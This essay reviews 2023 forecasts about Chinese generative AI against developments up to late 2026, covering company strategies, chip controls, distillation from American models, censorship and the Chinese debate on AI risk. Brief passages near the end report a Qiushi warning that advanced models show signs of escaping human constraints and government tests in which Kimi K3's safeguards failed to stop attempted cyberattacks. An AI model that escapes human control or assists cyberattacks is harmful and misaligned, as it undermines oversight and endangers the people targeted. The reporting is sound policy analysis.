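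The China Project's September survey, *This is the state of generative AI in China*, counted close to 100 Chinese developers of language models. Alibaba fitted Triolo's argument well. It had shown Tongyi Qianwen on 11 April, the same day as the CAC's draft, and Alibaba Cloud (2023) said that customers would be able to build their own AI features on the model. The survey named Taobao, DingTalk, the phone maker OPPO and Zhejiang University as users by September. Taobao and DingTalk belong to Alibaba, so only the other two are evidence of outside demand.

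Alibaba could also earn money from other developers' models. Caixin's *Alibaba Cloud Brings Meta's Next-Gen AI Model to Mainland* (2023) reports that Alibaba said in July it was the first company in mainland China to support Llama 2, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. Triolo saw this as a way round the chip controls, because Meta had already done the expensive training on its own hardware and a Chinese business only had to adapt the model to its own data. He wondered whether Washington would try to close this loophole, or whether the CAC would require a licence.

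In August Alibaba released two open-weight models of its own, Qwen-7B and a chat version. Each had 7 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. *Alibaba Cloud makes 7-billion-parameter LLM models open sourced* (Fan, 2023) reported that businesses could use them for free. A company in a developing country could now run a Chinese model on its own computers without paying Alibaba, which gave Triolo's April prediction some of the support it had lacked. He and Perera mentioned the release only briefly, and wrote that Alibaba's main interest was licensing its technology to organisations.

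SenseTime took the industry route from the start. On 10 April its chief executive, Xu Li, gave a live demonstration of its chatbot, SenseChat, which produced a story, some code and medical advice. TechNode's *Chinese AI firm SenseTime releases ChatGPT challenger that gives medical advice* (2023) reported that only government and corporate clients could use it. Xu predicted that chatbots in China would grow first in sales to businesses, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI little dragon SenseTime launches ChatGPT rival*. His prediction matched Triolo's view and came months before the Interim Measures, but SenseTime had always sold mainly to government and corporate clients, so its focus on them may have been partly habit.

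iFlytek, which like SenseTime was on the Entity List, relied on Huawei for hardware. Its Spark model came out in May, and TechNode's *iFlytek unveils large language model, claims it outperforms ChatGPT* (2023) relayed a report that the company had developed it on Huawei's Ascend chips. In August the two companies released Spark 2.0 together with a cluster of Huawei processors and storage for customers who wanted to build their own models. Triolo and Perera compared the cluster to Nvidia's A100 systems, but gave no figures for its speed.

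They also reported that a research institute of Xinhua, the state news agency, had ranked Spark above models from Baidu, SenseTime and Alibaba. Ma (2023), in the state-run *China Daily*'s *iFlytek's SparkDesk ranks first in domestic AI large language models*, adds that the test had 500 questions and that iFlytek came first in two of its four categories. A state agency's ranking of Chinese companies is weak evidence of quality, and iFlytek's own claims are weaker. Its chairman said in May that Spark already beat ChatGPT at writing, factual questions and mathematics. According to TechNode's *iFlytek claims its enhanced LLM is on par with GPT-3.5* (2023), the company said in October that Spark 3.0 was better than GPT-3.5 in Chinese and about as good in English, and made GPT-4 its target for 2024.

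On the day of that October announcement, iFlytek's shares fell by about 10% after social media users said one of its study tablets had produced an essay calling Mao Zedong "narrow-minded" and "intolerant". Reuters could not verify the story (*Shares in China's iFlyTek tumble after reports AI-powered device criticised Mao*), but investors evidently took it seriously. Education was one of the fields iFlytek had chosen for Spark. A specialised product still carries political risk if schoolchildren use it, so the safety Triolo saw in industry applications depends more on who the users are than on how narrow the field is.

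Huawei had the least interest in public chatbots. Triolo recalled its line as "We don't write poems." It sold versions of its Pangu model for mining, railways and drug discovery, and was adding versions for government, finance and manufacturing. It had trained an early version on its own Ascend 910 processors, but the US controls had stopped the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making more of them. Triolo expected the Chinese manufacturer SMIC to take over.

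Tencent released its Hunyuan model in early September and used it in some 50 of its own applications, for jobs such as writing up meetings and answering customers. It said that Hunyuan made up information 30% less often than Llama 2. Triolo and Perera warned that such claims were hard to verify, as were estimates that Baidu's Ernie 3.5 beat GPT-4 on some measures. Ernie scored well below GPT-4 on the AlignBench test in November.

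Triolo found ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, the hardest company to fit into his scheme. He said in August that it was "not clear" to him what it would do with generative AI, since it did not sell cloud services on the scale of Alibaba or Huawei. By the time of the survey, the CAC had approved ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, for public use. Michigan Public (2026) described Doubao as the most popular chatbot in China.

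All of these companies needed chips, and Triolo's assessment of the controls varied. In August he called them "a huge issue for the industry". A month later he and Perera wrote that the controls appeared to have minimal effect in the short to medium term, because the major firms had stockpiled Nvidia's chips and ordered about $5 billion more, mostly A800s. Both statements can be true if the companies were worried mainly about the future, and he and Perera acknowledged in their survey that Washington might soon ban the slower chips as well.

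Schaefer had been more careful in April. She thought the controls were clearly hurting China's ability to make advanced chips, but that nobody knew how much this would damage its AI. Rented servers and purchases through subsidiaries were "buying time", and a national project to link data centres in eight hubs and send training jobs to those with spare capacity might do the same. She also asked how many models China really needed. A Tencent vice-president was calling the competition a "war of a hundred models", and Baidu's Robin Li later said it had wasted enormous amounts of computing power, according to the China Media Project. If he was right, Chinese companies made their chip shortage worse by training so many similar models.

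### The debate about AI safety

In August, Kuo asked Triolo whether Chinese researchers shared the fear, then much discussed in the United States, that AI might threaten human survival. Triolo said that China had no large, independent AI safety community like those in the United States and Europe. He said that technology companies led the discussion and were trying to earn revenue, and that people tended to see AI as beneficial. He could recall one professor, he thought from Tsinghua University, who had signed one of the open letters about the danger. Kuo explained the difference by saying that China was in an optimistic *Star Trek* phase, while America had reached the more pessimistic phase of *Black Mirror*.

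In the survey, Triolo and Perera also found that debates about the dangers of artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could match people at almost any intellectual task, were "few and far between" in China, partly because no major non-governmental organisations were pushing for them. They gave two exceptions. Robin Li had spoken at a Beijing forum about harm to humanity, including the loss of control over advanced systems. Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, had called for testing and human control so that people could "press the stop button at critical moments". Triolo and Perera expected the debate to grow as more people used the technology.

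This account is probably fair to the companies, but it is less reliable about Chinese academics, who were not the main people Triolo had gone to see. A shortage of campaigning organisations does not show that researchers were unconcerned. Zhang's remarks suggest that the government was ready to talk abroad about loss of control, while its rules at home dealt mostly with content.

Triolo wanted Chinese companies and regulators to take part in international talks on AI, partly for the sake of American security. He said researchers in the two countries still published their work and knew roughly what the others were doing. If they stopped publishing, he argued, each side would be more likely to be surprised by a dangerous military use. He thought labels for AI-generated content were a practical place to start, because a Chinese standards body had just drafted detailed rules for both visible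 and hidden watermarks.

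## What has happened since, question by question

Chinese models still trail American ones, as The China Project's reporters expected in 2023, but most of the reasons they gave now look weaker. Triolo's optimism about the companies has held up better than his account of how they would succeed. Some of the 2023 claims were forecasts, but others described the situation at the time and may have been right then even if they no longer are.

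| Claim in 2023 | Type | Outcome by December 2026 | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese chatbots are well behind | Description | Right when written; the gap is now smaller but still there | How large it is on the hardest tasks |
| Good Chinese text is too scarce | Description | Plausible when written; no longer an obvious limit | How much Chinese labs rely on American models' answers |
| Censorship will make models less useful | Forecast | True for political questions, with no sign of it in mathematics or coding | What an uncensored version could do |
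| Chip controls severely restrict Chinese firms | Description | Overstated when written; closer to the truth now | How strictly Washington enforces its new rule |
| Firms will sell to industry first and the public later | Forecast | Failed | How much Chinese businesses really use AI |
| Debate about AI risk will grow | Forecast | Came true in official writing | Whether companies will act differently |

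### How far behind Chinese models are

In April 2023 the outlet judged Ernie Bot usable but well behind GPT-4. Since 2023, every model at the top of the research group Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The smallest gap has been four months, twice what Robin Li claimed for Ernie.

Most estimates for 2026 put the gap with the US frontier at four to eight months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI also found that the gap was widening. The Decoder suspected CAISI of a political agenda and pointed to independent measurements in which the gap stayed roughly constant. Britain's AI Security Institute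 put open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025, The Decoder reported. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. These last two estimates aren't limited to Chinese models, but many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

The gap in percentages is harder to interpret. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives 2.7%, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. Bloomberg Intelligence found 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported about 3% in October. Later that month the testing company Artificial Analysis revised its index, adding real software engineering, research tasks and more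 questions that it keeps private. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), the entrepreneur 祁 (2026) reports new scores of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which ranked fourth on the old version and twelfth on the new one.

The model had not changed, so the difference comes from the test. A benchmark that every strong model nearly passes can't separate them, and developers can prepare for public questions. 祁 thinks the revision exposed a gap that earlier benchmarks had hidden, and the results for Kimi K3 support him. Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, released K3 in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests by the evaluator Arena of front-end coding, which covers the part of a website that users see. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario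 Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model to come so close for another six months, according to Fortune (2026).

That same month, British and American government testers found K3 far behind the best American models at hacking. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 never gained full control of the target program in 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps and the best American models 28.5. The first test covers only Chrome's JavaScript engine, but K3 also trailed in the second. Long tasks seem to be the common weakness. 虎嗅网's *中美大模型2026年差距判断* (2026), a Chinese assessment based mainly on users' experience, found Chinese models close to American ones in short exchanges but prone to lose track in coding jobs that last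 for hours. It forecast that they would need another one to two years to catch up on such jobs.

They may need longer if American models speed up the work of building their successors. 祁 cites an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, probably because the company uses AI in its own research. A lead in coding could then become a lead in the pace of research, though he admits there is not yet enough evidence that this has happened between the two countries.

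#### The companies now in front

The China Project's reporters expected Baidu to lead. 祁's list of the models that were closing in on the American leaders in 2025 includes DeepSeek, Moonshot's Kimi, Alibaba's Qwen and Zhipu's GLM, but none from Baidu, SenseTime or iFlytek. CAISI's findings are consistent with his list. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and called it the most capable Chinese model at its release, and DeepSeek V4 took that place the following April. The three older companies may still sell plenty of AI in China, but their models no longer lead.

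Alibaba has done much better. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI scored Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2 within a point of one another, at about 145, compared with 152 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. This supports Triolo's choice to feature Alibaba prominently in his survey.

Neither Ding nor the reporters predicted the rise of DeepSeek or Moonshot. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) says that hardly anyone had heard of DeepSeek before it wiped $1 trillion off American technology shares in early 2025. DeepSeek belongs to High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades with deep learning. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* argues that this business had already given DeepSeek computing equipment and skilled staff. Ding was therefore partly right in 2023 that experience would matter, but a company could gain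 it outside the search and cloud businesses that reporters were watching.

### Whether Chinese text remained a limit

Good Chinese text may still be scarce, as Ding said in 2023, but this matters less because developers now train models on more than human writing. In distillation, a strong model answers questions or demonstrates tasks, and developers train another model on the results. As 祁 explains, the most valuable material for a programming task may be the record of how a strong model found the fault, tested a repair and tried again. Websites in any language contain few such records.

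Chinese researchers have used American models to train Chinese ones for some time. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had a second OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train a version of Qwen. Machine translation makes a shortage of Chinese text easier to overcome. Alibaba's researchers also used OpenAI's models to produce training material in languages other than Chinese.

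Sources disagree about how much training on American models has helped Chinese companies catch up. US agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this, but analysts told Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, that it was not the only explanation. An American official told Reuters that large-scale distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people who know the Chinese developers' work said that engineering, algorithms and data also mattered. Anthropic said in February 2026 that teams linked to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 accounts. The companies have not publicly confirmed the details.

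China's Commerce Ministry rejects the accusations. In a statement translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, it pointed to the very short interval between American and Chinese releases. That is a reasonable argument that Chinese companies did not copy the latest American model, but it does not rule out training on the previous one.

The reporters' description was plausible in 2023, but it does not explain today's gap. The Chinese assessment from June 2026 lists ordinary conversation in Chinese as an area where Chinese models have caught up. Reliance on American answers is a different weakness, and the Shanghai researchers themselves warned that too much of it could stifle original work.

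### What censorship did to the models

Both the April 2023 writer and Triolo expected censorship to reduce the quality of Chinese models somewhat. The models still avoid or distort political subjects. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025, it listed censorship among their shortcomings.

But there is little sign that censorship weakened the models' reasoning. The political limits remain, yet DeepSeek V4 now nearly matches the best American models in mathematics, though in no other area, according to The Decoder. Ernie was weak at mathematics. K3's success at coding is further evidence. Nobody can compare either model with an uncensored version of itself, so censorship may have weakened their reasoning slightly, but these results make a large effect unlikely.

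Chinese companies no longer lack users to learn from. ByteDance's Doubao now has 155 million weekly users, by 虎嗅网's count. According to the same assessment, American companies still learn more from their users because they see more real work from around the world. Their advantage now comes from who uses the products and for what, and censorship in China explains little of it.

Censorship affects answers less uniformly when models are published openly. A downloaded model keeps what it learned in training but not the filter on the company's website. This matters for Triolo's forecast about developing countries, because a foreign business can now avoid at least some of the censorship that might have deterred it.

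### What the chip controls did

Triolo's view that Chinese firms could manage under the controls in 2023 has held up better than Yeh's harsher one. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) concludes that the first controls had only a modest effect because of stockpiles and the chips Nvidia made specially for China. Former US officials told Gregory Allen, who testified to Congress on the subject, that the government had recognised the problem internally by December 2022. The government banned the A800 and H800, as Triolo and Perera had expected it might, but not until October 2023. Nvidia's disclosed sales to China in the 12 months between the first controls and the ban exceeded $9 billion.

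Chinese progress in 2023 and 2024 is poor evidence that chip controls can't work, because companies were training on hardware that the controls had let through. K3 is ambiguous for a similar reason. Analysts told Semafor that the model underlined the limits of the controls (*Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts*, 2026). But Moonshot trained it on Nvidia chips, including advanced Blackwell ones, according to OODA Loop's *Moonshot AI plans larger model despite US chip restrictions*, which summarises a report based on unnamed sources. If so, K3 shows that the controls leaked, not that Chinese labs can do without American chips. Days after the release, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because demand had strained its computing power, Semafor's *Demand for Chinese AI strains compute* (2026) reported.

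Chinese companies have also built substitutes, as Triolo predicted. Semicon Leaders Asia's *Chinese AI Chip Firms See Big Sales Growth After US Export Curbs* (2026) reports that the chip designer Moore Threads expected its 2025 revenue to rise by about 247%, to 1.52 billion yuan. This is roughly a fortieth of Nvidia's $9 billion, though Moore Threads is one of several Chinese suppliers and Huawei is much larger. The growth shows that Chinese customers want local chips or have to accept them, but not that these chips can train a model like K3.

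#### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies were already renting computers abroad in early 2023, but Washington took more than three years to act on this loophole. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes the export controls, revised its licensing policy for some chips in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). In November BIS (2026) announced a rule meant to stop companies from getting round the restrictions through data centres in third countries.

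The rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. It also requires licences for such chips in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on, but makes an exception for American-owned customers.

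Moonshot expects the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Zhipu, now called Z.AI, had planned to release its next large model, GLM-5.5, in November, but one source said the chip rule could push it into 2027. The model was already late, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes both pressures. If Chinese releases slow down in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of the delay the chip rule caused.

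Chinese labs have learned to do more with less computing power, which gives some support to Triolo's suggestion that the controls might make Chinese companies stronger. But efficiency may not remain their advantage. 祁 notes that some OpenAI and Google models now compete on cost as well as ability. Triolo also expected the hardware disadvantage to grow with time, and that may turn out to be the better forecast.

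### Industry applications and general models

Triolo expected Chinese firms to sell models to industry first and to the public later. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, which closed much of the gap, did nearly the opposite, building general models and publishing many of them for anyone to use. Chinese models made up about 41% of open-model downloads worldwide over the past year, according to figures from the model-sharing site Hugging Face reported by 虎嗅网. Downloads don't measure use, but CAISI found in 2025 that DeepSeek was contributing to a rapid rise in the global use of Chinese models.

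Triolo's point about Llama 2 fits this outcome, since businesses can now adapt Qwen or Kimi in the same way. Companies now build industrial models from general ones, so they no longer face the choice between the two that his 2023 argument suggested.

It is less clear how much Chinese industry uses these models. Ding (2024), in *China's AI Implementation Gap*, argued that a country gains most from a general-purpose technology by spreading it through the economy. He thinks the United States, for example, rose after 1870 mainly by adapting machine tools to almost every industry, rather than by dominating new inventions. He found China much weaker at spreading technology than at inventing it. In 2018, more than 85% of American firms used cloud computing, over twice the Chinese rate. China ranked 83rd in an international index of access to information technology, 67 places below the United States.

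Ding also cited a Chinese media report that he had translated in September 2023, the month of Triolo and Perera's survey. It found that many companies did not really use large models. The models performed poorly on specific industrial tasks, adapting them was expensive, and buyers could not compare them. These problems arose in the market that Triolo thought would be easier than the public one.

Much of Ding's evidence on the cloud and on small businesses dates from between 2013 and 2020, so it doesn't cover the effects of cheap open-weight models. He also acknowledged that other countries were slow to adopt AI. The Chinese government has since pushed harder for adoption, and in January 2026 eight agencies published a plan for AI in manufacturing that supports adapting and distilling models. Some reports from factories are also more favourable. Zhou (2026), in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181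 Chinese and US Firms*, wrote that the survey found Chinese AI in the physical world "awesome", though that word is the newsletter writer's. Success with robots also would not show that office staff or engineers have taken up language models.

Triolo was wrong about the order of events, but he may yet prove right that industry would matter to China. Ding's warning about adoption was the more careful position in 2023, but it needs to be checked against newer data.

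### The debate about AI risk

Official Chinese warnings about AI have become much stronger since 2023, in line with Triolo and Perera's forecast that the debate would grow. In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

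An essay in *Qiushi* carries more weight than an ambassador's speech abroad because the party publishes the journal to guide its own officials, but such an essay is not a rule. Singer and Sheehan found that Chinese AI regulation before ChatGPT concentrated on information control and paid little attention to the safety concerns growing in the West, and that Beijing loosens control when it feels technologically behind. If Chinese leaders come to believe that China is falling further behind, they will have reason to put growth before new restrictions, regardless of what the party publishes about survival.

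Company practice has changed less than the official language. British and American testers found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, and Moonshot had scheduled the model for open release within days. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results do not show whether those safeguards would have worked better. 祁 discusses self-improving AI mostly in terms of which country will win, and mentions safety as one reason a company might choose to hold back. He is only one entrepreneur, but his priorities are close to those Triolo heard from Chinese companies in 2023.
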